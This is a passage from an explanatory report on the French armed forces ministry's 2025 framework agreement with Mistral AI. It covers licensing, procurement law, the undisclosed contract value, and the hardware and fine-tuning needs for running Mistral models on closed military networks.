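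Owning the data does not settle who owns a model trained on them. A fine-tuned model can retain traces of its training documents and sometimes reproduce passages from them. If those documents were secret, the ministry has good reason to treat the new parameters as secret too and to stop the supplier from taking a copy. Mistral AI would not want to give up the rights to a proprietary model just because a customer had fine-tuned it. In one common compromise, the customer owns the adjustments and holds a licence for the original model. It is not known whether the French contract does this.

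The licence also determines how hard it would be for the ministry to leave Mistral. Only some of the company's models have permissive licences, although TechRepublic presents such licensing as its general practice. The ministry could keep running Mistral Large 3 after December 2028 whatever the contract provides, because that model's licence is open to everyone. Mistral Medium 3 is proprietary, so the right to keep using it would depend on the contract's exit terms. A staff that had built its working methods around that model might have to replace it quickly or accept a new price.

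The missing service levels would set out, for example, how fast the company must correct a fault or how long it must supply security updates for an old version. They matter more than usual because a team working on a closed military network cannot switch to another provider's website when a tool fails. Renewal is also uncertain. The AMIAD job advertisement mentions amendments and renewals, so the agency's contracts can include them, but it does not refer to this agreement.

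TechRepublic argues that a framework agreement gives the ministry flexibility and avoids reliance on a single custom-made system. This is reasonable about products, since the ministry can try several. But they all come from Mistral, and without knowing the exit terms, it is hard to judge how free the ministry would be to switch suppliers.

### What the press expected

The announced terms do not include a list of uses. The day after the announcement, TechRepublic said that details of specific uses were undisclosed, but suggested logistics, maintenance planning, intelligence analysis, decision support and simulation as possible uses. It also cited unnamed defence analysts on what AI in general can do for armed forces, such as sifting large volumes of sensor data or improving cyber defence. Hardly any of this is specific to Mistral AI.

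Army Recognition suggested more concrete uses. Soldiers could use the tools to work through captured documents, index lessons learned, prepare briefings, search maintenance libraries and turn scanned field reports into searchable data. The magazine said it had inferred these uses from the scope of the agreement and Mistral's range of products. They are sensible guesses, and language models do all of these tasks fairly well, but the magazine reported no order or installation.

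TechRepublic's article also covers a separate project for public administration. In November 2025, France and Germany announced plans for a partnership with Mistral AI and the German software company SAP, with binding framework agreements expected by mid-2026 and deployment between 2026 and 2030. These dates do not apply to the armed forces' agreement, which has a three-year term.

Slightly better evidence had appeared by the end of October 2026. The summary of Thierry's interview with AMIAD's deputy technical director mentions drafting arms contracts and planning naval missions, as well as the Pendragon robotic unit. Army Recognition had briefly mentioned mission preparation, but none of the early articles had suggested that the ministry would use Mistral AI to write its contracts with other suppliers.

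## How does a French defence framework agreement work?

A framework agreement sets the terms for future purchases before the buyer knows exactly what it will need. According to GIP Maximilien's *Lexique* (2025), a glossary for public buyers, the two sides agree on matters such as prices, delivery times and the kinds of goods or services on offer. This suited the ministry, which could hardly have listed in December 2025 every tool the forces would want from Mistral AI by 2028.

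The European Union's *Directive 2009/81/EC* (2009) coordinates how member states award defence and security contracts. France applies it through its public procurement code, the *Code de la commande publique* (2023). The code defines defence and security contracts as those through which the state or one of its public bodies buys weapons or other war material, security equipment that involves classified or protected information, or goods and services directly linked to either. The definition also covers contracts for services with a specifically military purpose.

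Fine-tuning a model on intelligence reports would easily meet that last condition, whereas a chatbot for a pay office would look like ordinary software. The agreement with Mistral AI seems to cover both kinds of work. EU law lets a buyer apply the defence rules to both if it has objective reasons for combining them in a single contract. The ministry probably used the defence rules, although no public account of the agreement confirms this.

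### Purchase orders and subsequent contracts

French Business Law's *Article R2362-2* translates the rule that determines how a buyer purchases under a defence framework agreement. If the agreement settles all the terms, the buyer issues purchase orders, which is enough for a licence at a listed price. If it leaves some terms open, the two sides must settle them in a subsequent contract, as they would for a custom agent whose difficulty nobody can estimate in advance.

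One framework agreement can use both methods. The DGA's *Fourniture de centrales inertielles de hautes performances embarquables sur aéronefs* (2026) is a notice for a 60-month agreement with a single supplier of navigation units for test aircraft. It has three parts:

- a fixed part, for the first unit, its documentation and training;
- a part for purchase orders, covering further units and routine maintenance;
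- a part for subsequent contracts, covering repairs and special studies that the DGA could not yet define.

A similar mixture would suit the agreement with Mistral AI. The company can price models and software in advance, but its engineers' work on unfamiliar military data is harder to price. With only one supplier, a subsequent contract involves no new competition. The buyer asks the company to complete its offer on the points the framework agreement left open, within that agreement's limits.

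### What notification changes

The ministry notified Mistral AI of the contract on 16 December 2025. Notification bound the company to the agreed terms and allowed the ministry to begin ordering, but did not necessarily involve a purchase. Before then, Mistral AI had no contractual right to payment for any work it might have started early.

The ministry has to buy something only if the contract guarantees a minimum. In the DGA's navigation contract, the fixed part is the minimum, and the state does not commit to reaching the ceiling of one million euros. If the agreement with Mistral AI has a minimum and the ministry orders less, the company can claim its lost profit on the difference. Without a minimum, the ministry could lawfully order nothing for three years. Neither side has publicly mentioned a minimum.

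Even without a minimum, the buyer accepts some exclusivity. A written answer from the Assemblée nationale on ordinary public contracts describes a framework agreement as a closed system, in which only the chosen suppliers can receive orders. Before April 2016, buyers could use other suppliers only for small occasional needs, worth up to 1% of the contract and 10,000 euros before tax. The rules in force since then dropped that limit and loosened the exclusivity somewhat. The wording of the contract determines how strictly the exclusivity binds the ministry. In any case, the ministry can still build its own tools, such as GenIAl.intradef, because the first article of the code leaves public buyers free to use their own means.

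French public contracts also give the state powers that a private customer lacks. Under the code, the ministry can supervise the work and change the terms on its own authority, as long as it does not upset the contract's overall balance. It can also end the contract in the public interest, normally with compensation. Mistral AI has no equivalent general right to end it. The agreement therefore binds the company more tightly than the ministry, which may owe little beyond payment for what it orders.

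### An order from start to finish

Suppose SHOM, the navy's hydrographic service, wants a tool for searching its old survey reports. The dates, prices and test results below are invented, and the example assumes SHOM can place its own orders.

1. **Request.** In March 2027 SHOM asks for a tool that lets 200 employees search 400,000 scanned pages.
2. **Check.** AMIAD confirms that the framework agreement covers the request and that no other service already has a suitable tool. It also checks that the documents may be stored on the intended network.
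3. **Order.** The price list gives 40,000 euros for installation, 300 euros per user per year and 1,000 euros per day of an engineer's time. SHOM orders the installation, 200 licences for one year and 30 days of work. The total is 40,000 + 60,000 + 30,000 = 130,000 euros before tax.
4. **Acceptance.** SHOM's staff run 500 searches to which they already know the answers. The order requires the right report to appear among the first ten results in 90% of cases. The tool manages 430 out of 500, or 86%, so SHOM postpones acceptance. Mistral AI's engineers improve the reading of faded tables, the tool reaches 465 out of 500, or 93%, and SHOM accepts it.
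5. **Payment.** Mistral AI sends an invoice for 156,000 euros, including 20% value-added tax. SHOM has 30 days to pay.

If SHOM also wanted a model to interpret sonar readings, the price list might have no suitable entry. SHOM, AMIAD and the company would have to agree on the work and its price in a subsequent contract. Reaching that agreement could easily take longer than the entire first purchase.

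### How long the agreement may last

French law limits an ordinary framework agreement with a ministry to four years. For defence and security, the limit is in principle seven years, according to a legal article by le Fustec (2021). The limits are meant to let companies compete for the business regularly and to keep any supplier from becoming too dominant. Buyers may exceed them only in exceptional cases and must justify doing so.

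The agreement with Mistral AI lasts three years, which is within both limits, so its length would be lawful even if a court treated it as an ordinary software contract. The ministry could have asked for up to four more years under the defence rules and has not explained why it didn't. A short term is sensible, though, because products in this field age quickly.

The European limit on the length of defence framework agreements is about to rise. On 9 October 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to a directive that revises the defence procurement rules, EUbusiness' *Final green light to laws boosting EU defence industry* (2026) reported. The agreed text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), allows framework agreements of up to ten years, with the stated purpose of helping member states form longer partnerships with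 industry. France still has to change its own law, and Wolf Theiss' *EU defence procurement reform* expects member states to do so in 2027 and 2028.

The longer limit of ten years could therefore be available when the current agreement ends in December 2028. Ten years may be reasonable for navigation units, but Mistral AI has existed for less than half that time.

The end date also affects the last orders. According to French Business Law's *Article R2162-5 of the French Public procurement code*, a buyer can issue orders under an ordinary framework agreement only while the agreement is valid. The work may continue afterwards, but not for so long that the buyer avoids reopening competition. Defence agreements probably follow the same principle. If so, SHOM could order a one-year licence in early December 2028 and use it for most of 2029, but a five-year licence ordered on the same day would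 be hard to justify.

### Lawful routes to a single supplier

A defence buyer can award a contract through a formal procedure, through a simpler one that it designs itself, or without advertising or competition, according to the code as translated by the legal website French Business Law. The formal procedure normally applies above a threshold, which for defence goods and services was 443,000 euros before tax in December 2025. *Fiche 12. Marchés publics* (2026), a guide from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, gives this figure. The threshold fell to 432,000 euros in January 2026, and the revised directive will raise it to two million.

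The buyer has to value a framework agreement at the highest estimated total of all orders over its full term. The agreement with Mistral AI covers an entire ministry for three years, so it very probably exceeded the threshold for a formal procedure. The ministry would then have needed either to follow one or to have a legal reason not to.

| Route | Main condition | How well it fits the agreement with Mistral AI |
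|---|---|---|
| Competition after a published notice | The buyer announces its need and compares offers on stated criteria | Well; the winner can be a single company |
| Negotiation without prior publication | A failed tender, certain kinds of urgency, or only one company able to do the work | Arguably, for proprietary models |
| Exclusion for research services | The buyer does not own the results exclusively, or does not pay the full cost | Poorly, for finished products |
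| Exclusion for war material, under Article 346 of the EU treaty | Essential security interests require it | Doubtfully, for office tools |
| Exclusion to protect secrets | The normal rules would force the state to reveal information against its essential security interests | Possibly, for classified uses |
| Exclusion for intelligence | The purchase is for intelligence activities | For part of the agreement at most |

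In a competitive procedure, the buyer publishes a notice, companies apply, and the buyer negotiates with those it selects. Choosing a single winner is normal. The March 2025 partnership would not have prevented such a procedure. The Conseil d'État's guide advises buyers to talk to companies before defining their needs, provided that they do not write the specifications around one company's proposal. But after months of joint work, the ministry would have had to take care that Mistral AI did not start with an unfair advantage.

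Wanting to avoid foreign technology does not by itself justify skipping a competition. The DGA allowed only companies from the EU and the European Economic Area to bid for its navigation contract, although others could still take part as subcontractors. The ministry could likewise have held a competition for AI models among European developers only.

The directive allows negotiation without prior publication, in which a buyer approaches one company directly, if an earlier tender produced no suitable offers, if a crisis leaves no time for the normal deadlines, or if an unforeseeable event that the buyer did not cause makes the purchase extremely urgent. The partnership took most of a year to become a contract, so neither kind of urgency fits, although the ministry might have argued that the war in Ukraine was a continuing crisis.

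The most plausible ground for awarding the agreement without competition is that only one company could do the work, for technical reasons or because it held exclusive rights. Mistral AI holds exclusive rights to models such as Mistral Medium 3, but other companies also sell language models. The ministry would have had to show that its needs for independence and secrecy ruled them out. That argument is reasonable, but a rival could have challenged it.

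The exclusion for research services covers basic and applied research and experimental development, including technology demonstrators, but not pre-production prototypes, industrial design or manufacturing. The research strand of the March memorandum fits this exclusion well, especially if Mistral AI kept rights to the results. The "industrialisation" strand and access to finished software do not fit it.

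Article 346 lets a member state depart from the EU's market rules to protect its essential security interests. The exception's first form covers arms, munitions and war material. The EU's Court of Justice has read it narrowly, so a government has to show that the exception is necessary. A model built into a weapon might qualify, but a program that summarises personnel files almost certainly would not. The second form protects information whose disclosure would harm essential security, so it fits secret uses of AI better. Even then, a buyer has to explain why a restricted procedure with security-cleared bidders could not have protected its secrets.

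Catherine Vautrin declared defence AI an essential security interest in June 2026, six months after the agreement's notification. Her decision cannot have been the legal basis for the agreement, but the ministry could rely on it when arranging a successor. A buyer that uses one of these exclusions must still follow the code's rules on payment deadlines and subcontracting.

Neither Marchandon nor Army Recognition names the procurement route that the ministry took. A notice for this contract in the BOAMP, France's official bulletin of public contracts, or in TED, its EU counterpart, would state the procedure, but a contract awarded under an exclusion may have no notice. Direct negotiation seems a little more likely than a competition, though the evidence is weak. The press accounts mention no rival bidders, and the ministry had already chosen Mistral AI as its partner.

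The revised directive adds another route, not available in 2025, that might have suited AMIAD. A buyer will be able to pay several companies for competing research and then buy the best result without a further competition, for up to ten times the value of the research contract. The companies must be under European control.

### One supplier for the whole ministry

The main advantage of a ministry-wide agreement is speed. In a restricted procedure, one of the formal ways to award a contract, the directive's minimum deadlines normally total 77 days: 37 for companies to apply and 40 for those selected to make an offer. The buyer then has to compare the offers. A service such as SHOM can skip all of this when it orders under an existing agreement. This saves time on every order and matters most to small bodies with few purchasing specialists.

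A common supplier also lets AMIAD apply one set of security checks. This only partly reduces the work, because a tool that is safe on an office network may still need separate approval for a ship or a headquarters. Pooling the orders should also help the ministry negotiate on price, at least before it signs the agreement.

There is also an industrial argument, because under the code the principles that govern defence contracts also serve to strengthen Europe's defence industry. IRIS (2026), a French think tank, argues that reforming the EU's defence procurement rules makes sense only as part of an industrial policy based on European preference. A large contract for a French AI company fits that policy, but so would choosing several European companies, and the law allows framework agreements with more than one supplier.

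The strongest objection is that the ministry may find it hard to leave. It can legally stop ordering, subject to any minimum, or end the contract, but by then its staff may have built hundreds of tools around one company's models, with instructions, tests and training data to match. Under the directive, the technical difficulties of changing supplier are among the circumstances that can justify a framework agreement longer than the normal limit, so a ministry that let itself become dependent could later cite that dependence as a reason to continue.

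Less competition could also mean higher prices and lower quality for the ministry. Once the agreement is in force, Mistral AI does not have to compete for each order. If another developer released a much better model in 2027, the ministry would need a separate contract to order it. The ministry could test several open-weight models on its own machines at little cost, but it would get no support from their developers.

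On balance, a single supplier is reasonable for a first three-year agreement, provided the ministry can still switch to another. To do so, it would need to own its test questions and prepared data, and build tools that do not depend on one company's software. It is not known whether the contract requires any of this.

The DGA is applying similar thinking to military systems in its autumn 2026 review of contract clauses, which La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026) attributes to DGA head Patrick Pailloux. The DGA wants to require open architectures, whose documented connections let a customer add or replace one component without rebuilding the rest. A ship's command system built this way could accept an AI tool from a supplier that did not help build it.

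The DGA (2024) gives its purchasing staff a set of standard clauses, with commentary, that varies with how secret the information is. Because buyers reuse these clauses, a new one on open architecture could spread to many contracts fairly quickly.

The review could help Mistral AI by making it harder for manufacturers to keep its models out of their systems, but the same principle would make the company easier to replace. There is no sign that the new clauses will apply to the December 2025 agreement. The ministry could try to add them by amendment, but it would be more natural to include them in the next contract. It would probably have to start drafting that contract in 2027 to have it in place by December 2028.

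## Why is the value undisclosed, and what can be said about it?

The ministry announced its agreement with Mistral AI without giving an amount. Army Recognition and L'Usine Nouvelle both call the value undisclosed. Neither the ministry nor the company appears to have given a reason, and no reliable figure seems to have come out in the eleven months since.

The ministry may have classified the amount, promised Mistral AI to keep it confidential, or just left it out of a press release. The last explanation is quite plausible, because a framework agreement has no single price. In January 2026 the ministry could not have known what it would spend by December 2028, since that depended on orders it had not yet placed.

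### Four meanings of "value"

The "value" of a framework agreement can be the minimum the buyer guarantees to spend, the buyer's estimate of what it will need, the ceiling on all orders, or the total of the orders it places. The table shows how far these can differ in an invented three-year agreement for AI software. The figures are before tax and are not estimates of the French contract's value.

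| Meaning | Invented amount | When the buyer knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum | €1 million | At signature |
| Estimate | €12 million | Before it chooses a supplier |
| Ceiling | €30 million | At signature, or earlier if it advertises the contract |
| Orders placed | €7 million | When the agreement ends |

In this example, the buyer places orders worth 1.5 million euros in the first year, 2.5 million in the second and 3 million in the third. The supplier could truthfully announce a contract worth up to 30 million euros, and an auditor could later report that it had cost 7 million. Including value-added tax at 20% would raise the ceiling to 36 million, but the buyer would receive the same goods and services.

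The figures for a real contract can differ just as widely. BOAMP's *Accord-cadre pour la mise à disposition de solutions d’IA* (2026) is the award notice for a purchase by the Caisse des Dépôts group, which now uses Mistral AI's products. The group estimated the value at 70 million euros before tax but guaranteed no minimum, so it had not committed to ordering anything. It set ceilings of 80 million for AI services and 60 million for computing power. The notice gives the sum of the two ceilings, 140 million, as the value of all the contracts awarded. A journalist could have reported either 70 or 140 million from the same document.

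### Does the agreement have a ceiling?

The agreement with Mistral AI very probably has a ceiling. In June 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case between Simonsen & Weel and two Danish regions, that buyers must state a framework agreement's maximum quantity or value when they advertise it. France changed its procurement code two months later. Since 1 January 2022, buyers have had to set a maximum in every framework agreement they conclude, according to Vigo Avocats' *Newsletter droit public septembre 2021* (2021). The same rule covers defence framework agreements, according to the translation in French Business Law's *Article R2362-1 of the French Public procurement code*.

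A maximum lets companies judge whether a contract is worth bidding for. It also stops a buyer from advertising a small agreement and then using it for very large purchases.

If the ministry relied on one of the exclusions from the normal rules, the law may not have required a maximum. But the contract could still have one, because buyers tend to reuse standard clauses. The DGA's *Recueil commenté de clauses contractuelles-types MDS* (2024) covers excluded contracts as well as ordinary defence ones, and it no longer includes model clauses for purchase orders with neither a minimum nor a maximum. The DGA handles some of AMIAD's purchasing, so its clauses may well have shaped this agreement.

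The maximum could be a quantity rather than a sum of money, such as a number of licences and days of engineers' time. The contract might then contain no total in euros, although anyone with the price list could calculate one.

### Award notices

A buyer that follows the EU's defence procurement directive must send an award notice for publication within 48 days of concluding a framework agreement. That deadline fell on 2 February 2026, counting from the notification on 16 December 2025. The duty also applies when a buyer negotiates with one company without advertising, and the buyer must then justify this choice in the notice. The buyer does not have to publish a further notice for each order, so outsiders may learn the agreement's maximum value but not how much was spent.

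No one appears to have found an award notice for the Mistral AI agreement. This would be normal if the ministry used an exclusion, but it is weak evidence that the ministry did so, since a notice with a vague title can be hard to find.

An award notice can also show how much competition there was. The Caisse des Dépôts received eight bids for its AI services and four for its computing power. A similar notice from the ministry would show whether Mistral AI had any rivals for the defence contract.

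### Possible grounds for secrecy

The directive lets a buyer leave information out of an award notice if publishing it would harm the public interest, particularly defence or security interests. A buyer can also withhold information to protect a company's legitimate commercial interests or fair competition between suppliers. The ministry could have used any of these grounds, but nothing published shows that it did.

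Defence secrecy is a much stronger reason to withhold the details of orders than their total value. A list of orders by service and date could show a foreign intelligence agency which parts of the ministry were adopting AI and how quickly. A three-year spending ceiling for the whole ministry would reveal very little about either, especially if the buyer set it well above its expected needs.

Commercial secrecy mainly protects unit prices. If Mistral AI gave the ministry a large discount and the price became public, other customers would ask for the same terms and competitors would know what price they had to beat. But nobody can work out the price of a licence from a total that also covers software and engineers' time, without knowing the number of users.

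French law on access to official documents draws a similar line. Anyone can ask to see a signed public contract, but the administration can withhold defence and business secrets. In a 2016 case about a hospital in Perpignan, the Conseil d'État held that the winner's total price is in principle open to the public, but that the detailed unit prices normally are not, because they reflect the company's commercial strategy. Buyers sometimes mention these limits in their notices. For example, a notice in BOAMP (2026) for a training contract in Metz offers access to the contract papers on written request, subject to the winner's commercial interests. The amount in that notice is the maximum over the initial period and three renewals.

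Defence buyers and their suppliers publish a good deal about other contracts, so the military subject does not by itself explain why the value is undisclosed. TED's *Fourniture d’un système de communication pour le combattant débarqué et prestations associées* is an open call for bids to supply soldiers on foot with a communication system. The DGA stated a ceiling for its navigation units. Airbus gave a ceiling of 50 million euros for its contract to add AI to military systems, which is a closer comparison. The ministry could presumably have published a similar maximum for Mistral AI, unless something about this agreement makes even the ceiling sensitive.

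### The "$14B deal"

In January 2026 a headline wrongly called the agreement a "$14B deal". The $14 billion is Mistral AI's valuation at the time, about 12 billion euros, converted into dollars. A valuation is what investors think a whole company is worth, and it does not depend on what any one customer pays.

A rough check against official figures suggests the headline's 12 billion euros was implausible. Over three years, the ministry would have had to pay Mistral AI 4 billion euros a year. That is nearly three times all defence innovation spending for 2026, which senators Allizard and Jourda put at 1.4 billion euros in their November 2025 report.

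### What budgets can show

Smaller budgets are less useful for estimating the agreement's value. Army Recognition reports that the ministry's defence AI strategy received 130 million euros in the 2024 budget. This amount is due to double by the end of the current military programming law in 2030, which would bring it to about 260 million. In March 2025, ActuIA reported that AMIAD's budget was 300 million euros.

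These figures are hard to reconcile because the agency's budget in early 2025 would be more than twice what the whole strategy received the year before. They may cover different periods, or one of them may include commitments for later years. Official documents do not explain the difference, since Rauch's budget report has no separate line for AMIAD.

Even AMIAD's exact budget would reveal little about the contract's value. The agency also has to pay for staff, research and its own products, and outsiders do not know how much goes to suppliers. The budget is not a safe upper limit either, because the CEA, ONERA and SHOM may pay for their orders from their own budgets. The agreement's ceiling could also be well above planned spending, as it was in the Caisse des Dépôts contract.

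### Mistral AI's other contracts

Mistral AI's deals with other customers differ from the defence agreement in ways that affect the price.

Mistral AI's best-known customer deal is its 100-million-euro partnership with CMA CGM, which shows that a single large customer can be worth that much to the company. But a shipping company and a defence ministry need different tools. The ministry has extra costs, such as work on closed networks and engineers with security clearances, though it may save money by supplying the computers itself.

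The Caisse des Dépôts deal looks more promising as a guide because its spending ceiling and expected number of users are both public. If the group spent the full 80 million euros allowed for AI services over the contract's maximum four years, the average would be 500 euros per user per year for the initial 40,000 users, or 200 euros for the 100,000 that Caisse des Dépôts (2026) gives as its upper figure.

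Neither average is the price of a Mistral AI licence. The 80 million is a limit, and it also covers consulting. A group formed by Computacenter and Sopra Steria, two large IT services companies, won both parts of the contract, and Mistral AI's products are among those available through the group's framework. The notice does not show how much of the money would go to Mistral AI.

The number of users in the ministry is also unknown. At 200 euros per user a year, access for 500 specialists would cost 300,000 euros over three years, while access for 250,000 employees would cost 150 million. That range is too wide to be a useful estimate, and it excludes installation and fine-tuning.

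Universities pay for Mistral AI's models in a different way. The presentation *MISTRAL ESR* (2026) describes a trial organised by Amue, an agency that French universities share. The trial divides access to Mistral Medium 3.1 into shares, each allowing 150,000 tokens a day for 300 days, or 45 million in all. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. By February 2026, 72 institutions had reserved 515 of the 540 shares. Amue had sent them quotes, but its presentation does not include the prices.

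One purpose of the trial is to find out what such services would cost on a larger scale before Amue prepares its own framework agreement. This suggests that even a well-organised civilian buyer had trouble predicting its costs in early 2026. The defence ministry may have had the same difficulty two months earlier, in which case a high ceiling would have been a sensible precaution.

The civil-service trial is the weakest guide to the agreement's value. The French Ministry of the Economy's contribution was a maximum, and any money the digital directorate did not use stayed in the ministry's budget programme, so the trial may have cost less.

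### Should the ministry publish the amount?

Parliament has good reason to want a figure, because deputies and senators vote on the defence budget. Without one, they cannot tell whether the agreement is a modest software purchase or one of the ministry's larger commitments to AI, or judge how much public money supports a single company. The value also matters because a contract with very few orders would do little to build a French AI industry, although Army Recognition argues that the amount is less important than the signal that France wants such an industry inside defence planning.

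The Caisse des Dépôts, the universities and the civil service have all arranged to use Mistral AI's products, and each would negotiate better if it knew what the others paid. But if the ministry received a special price, it has a reason to keep that price secret. Mistral AI may have accepted a low price because military work improves its reputation, and it would be less willing to do so again if every other customer then demanded the same price.

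The state can check suppliers' costs in defence contracts under rules set by a decree of April 2024. These checks could detect an excessive price even without public scrutiny, but Parliament would not learn from them what the ministry had spent.

Publishing only the agreement's ceiling and any guaranteed minimum would probably be the best compromise. Parliament would have an idea of the scale, while unit prices and individual orders would stay confidential. The case for keeping these two figures secret is much weaker than it is for the rest of the contract.

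Several documents could still reveal the amount:

- **An award notice** in the BOAMP or TED could give the ceiling or an estimate, and might also show the number of bids.
- **The signed contract** should contain any minimum and maximum. Someone whose request for it the ministry refuses can turn to CADA, the commission on access to administrative documents, and then to a court.
- **A ministerial answer to a written question** from a deputy or senator could give the orders placed so far. The finance committees' budget rapporteurs can also demand documents from the ministry, except on secret defence matters.
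- **An audit by the Cour des comptes**, the state audit court, could compare spending with the original estimate.
- **A notice for the next contract** would have to state a new maximum if the ministry opens it to competition before December 2028. The ministry would probably base that maximum partly on what it had spent under the current agreement.

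## How can Mistral's models run on the ministry's own computers?

A language model is stored as a set of large files that hold its parameters (or weights) and a few small files that describe how to use them. To run the model on-premises, in its own buildings and under its own control, the ministry needs these files and enough processors. The ministry has not published its procedure for installing Mistral AI's models, but the steps are broadly the same on any closed network. The company's instructions for Mistral Large 3, its December 2025 flagship model, give a good idea of them.

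### From download to daily use

An engineer first downloads the model's files on a computer with internet access. Large 3's files total about 675 gigabytes (GB), which fits on one portable drive. The engineer computes a checksum, a short code that changes if even one byte of a file changes, and compares it with the published one. The engineer then scans the files for malicious code and moves them to the closed network on a tightly controlled drive or through a link that only lets data in. At one gigabit per second, copying Large 3 takes an hour and a half.

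The program that runs the model also has to be brought into the closed network. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, the technical description published with the model, recommends an open-source program called vLLM. The usual installation command downloads vLLM from the internet, which is impossible there, so engineers would bring in a complete package prepared outside.

vLLM then copies the weights into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and waits for requests at an address on the internal network. Mistral AI recommends running the model on a central server to which users' programs send their questions. A whole headquarters can share one installation, and its staff need only ordinary computers.

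A newly installed model contains nothing from the ministry's internal files. The usual solution is retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages in the ministry's documents and adds them to the user's question, and the model answers from them. The model's parameters stay the same, so staff can ask about a new manual as soon as the search program has indexed it. The search program must also check user accounts and return only documents the user may read, so that an officer cannot get a summary of a file he may not open.

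Security officials must also approve the installation for a particular level of secrecy. The atomic energy commission, one of the bodies that can use the framework agreement, shows how this works in practice. A draft charter from the CEA (2026) sets out which AI tools its staff may use:

| Information | Internal AI tools | Internet AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Allowed | Allowed |
| For circulation within the CEA | Allowed | Forbidden |
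| Confidential or restricted | If the tool's conditions of use permit it | Forbidden |
| Classified | Only Scott.ia, a tool of the military division, under its conditions of use | Forbidden |

Maïa, the CEA's tool for unclassified work, runs on Mistral AI's models. In June 2026 the CEA renewed its agreement with the company for Maïa, which serves 22,000 staff, after more than two years of joint work (CEA, 2026). That work therefore began before the ministry's March 2025 memorandum. The CEA has not disclosed whether the renewal is an order under the ministry's framework agreement. The charter does not name the model behind Scott.ia.

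The charter puts Mistral AI's own online chatbot in the same category as ChatGPT, so staff may enter only public information into it. A CEA engineer can give an internal memo to a Mistral model on Maïa but not to one on the company's website, because the rule depends more on where the model runs than on the developer's nationality.

The ministry can already run office tools on its internal network, Intradef. The network has its own cloud, a secure base for AI services called Artemis.IA, and installed computing capacity, according to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces. Planning naval missions, one of the uses Thierry reported, would probably need a more protected network.

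Updates follow the same route as the original files. A careful team imports the new version, runs it on a fixed set of test questions and keeps the old one in case the results are worse. vLLM and the processors' control software also need security fixes, which arrive later than they would on a connected computer.

### How much memory Mistral Large 3 needs

Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, and the memory they occupy depends on how precisely the computer stores each one. Mistral AI's standard version uses a format called FP8, which takes one byte per parameter:

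675 billion parameters × 1 byte = 675 GB

Many data-centre GPUs, such as the H100 from the American company NVIDIA, have 80 GB of memory, so storing Large 3's 675 GB of weights takes at least nine of them. Nine would leave only 45 GB for working memory, which holds the model's intermediate results for every conversation in progress. The working memory needed grows with the number of users and the length of their documents, and Large 3 accepts about 256,000 tokens at a time, enough for several books.

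GPUs usually come in servers of eight, so needing nine means buying a second server. To avoid this, Mistral AI suggests using either newer processors with more memory or a compressed version of the model in a format called NVFP4. Compression can reduce precision, and the company recommends the FP8 format to customers who plan to fine-tune the model. The least compressed version, BF16, needs several servers, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*.

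| Model and format | Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | Suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large 3, BF16 | 2 | 1,350 GB | Several servers |
| Large 3, FP8 | 1 | 675 GB | One server with eight H200s (1,128 GB) |
| Large 3, NVFP4 | About 0.56 | About 380 GB | One server with eight 80 GB H100s (640 GB) |
| Ministral 3 14B, FP8 | 1 | 14 GB | One GPU |
| Ministral 3 8B, FP8 | 1 | 8 GB | One small GPU |

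Large 3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most parameters belong to separate blocks called experts. At each stage of the calculation, a component called a router selects a few experts to process the current token. Large 3 therefore uses only 41 billion of its parameters, about 6%, for each token, and needs about a sixteenth of the arithmetic that using all of them would require.

Using only some of the parameters for each token does not reduce the memory needed, because the router picks experts again for every token, and different users' questions need different experts at the same time. Loading the active parameters from disk each time would be too slow. A fast disk reads about 7 GB per second, so reading the 41 GB of active parameters would take almost six seconds per token, or about ten minutes for a paragraph of 100 tokens. An H200 can read the same amount from its own memory in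 under a hundredth of a second.

A vehicle has no room for a server with eight such processors, but it could run one of Mistral AI's small Ministral 3 models. NVIDIA lists versions with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. The 8-billion-parameter version needs about 84 times less memory than Large 3 but does only about five times less arithmetic per token. It could run on a rugged computer with one 16 GB GPU and would keep working if jamming cut the radio link, but it would make more mistakes than Large 3 on difficult questions. Embedded models were one of the research themes of the March 2025 memorandum, but there is no public evidence of a Ministral model in a French military vehicle.

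### Fine-tuning on defence data

Retrieval works well for facts that change, while fine-tuning is better for teaching a model a way of working, such as how to fill in a service's standard forms.

Suppose an intelligence staff wants a model to turn free-text field reports into a fixed format. Experts pair perhaps 5,000 reports with correctly formatted versions and set 500 aside. The training software gives the model one of the remaining reports, compares its output with the correct version token by token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct version more likely. It repeats this many thousands of times. The team then tests the model on the 500 reserved reports and on general questions, because fine-tuning for one task can make a model worse at others.

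Training a model takes far more memory than running it. With a common method, the software stores about 16 bytes per parameter, covering the weights, the corrections to them and the running averages of those corrections. At that rate, Large 3 would need 10,800 GB, or at least 77 H200s. The 8-billion-parameter Ministral would need 128 GB, which just fits on one H200.

Many teams reduce the computing required by using low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional tables of numbers beside them. A table of 8,192 by 8,192 has about 67 million entries, while two narrow tables of 8,192 by 16 together have about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. Neither the ministry nor Mistral AI has disclosed which method they use.

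A fine-tuned model may need as much protection as the documents it was trained on, because it can reproduce parts of them. Retrieval software can check a user's rights before it fetches a document, but fine-tuning spreads the information across the model's parameters, where there is no reliable way to restrict it to certain users. The safest rule is to classify the model at the level of the most highly classified document in its training data.

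A model can also reveal secrets without repeating text from its training data. If an enemy obtained a model that recognises radar signals, they could test it to find out which radars the French forces had recorded. This is a problem for vehicles, because an enemy might capture one carrying a small model trained on secret recordings. Encrypting the files helps, but it may be wiser to train models for vehicles on less sensitive data.

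### Asgard

The ministry built a supercomputer, Asgard, to train AI models on secret data. The name stands for *Architecture souveraine de génération d'intelligence artificielle pour la recherche et la défense*, roughly "sovereign architecture for generating AI for research and defence", according to the committee's chairman in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025).

The Ministère des Armées (2024) announced on 24 October 2024 that it had given the contract to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American computer maker, and the French telecoms company Orange. The machine would stand at Mont-Valérien in Suresnes, just west of Paris, and have no internet connection. French citizens with security clearance would maintain it. It was meant to train and specialise AI models on confidential data, for defence companies as well as the forces.

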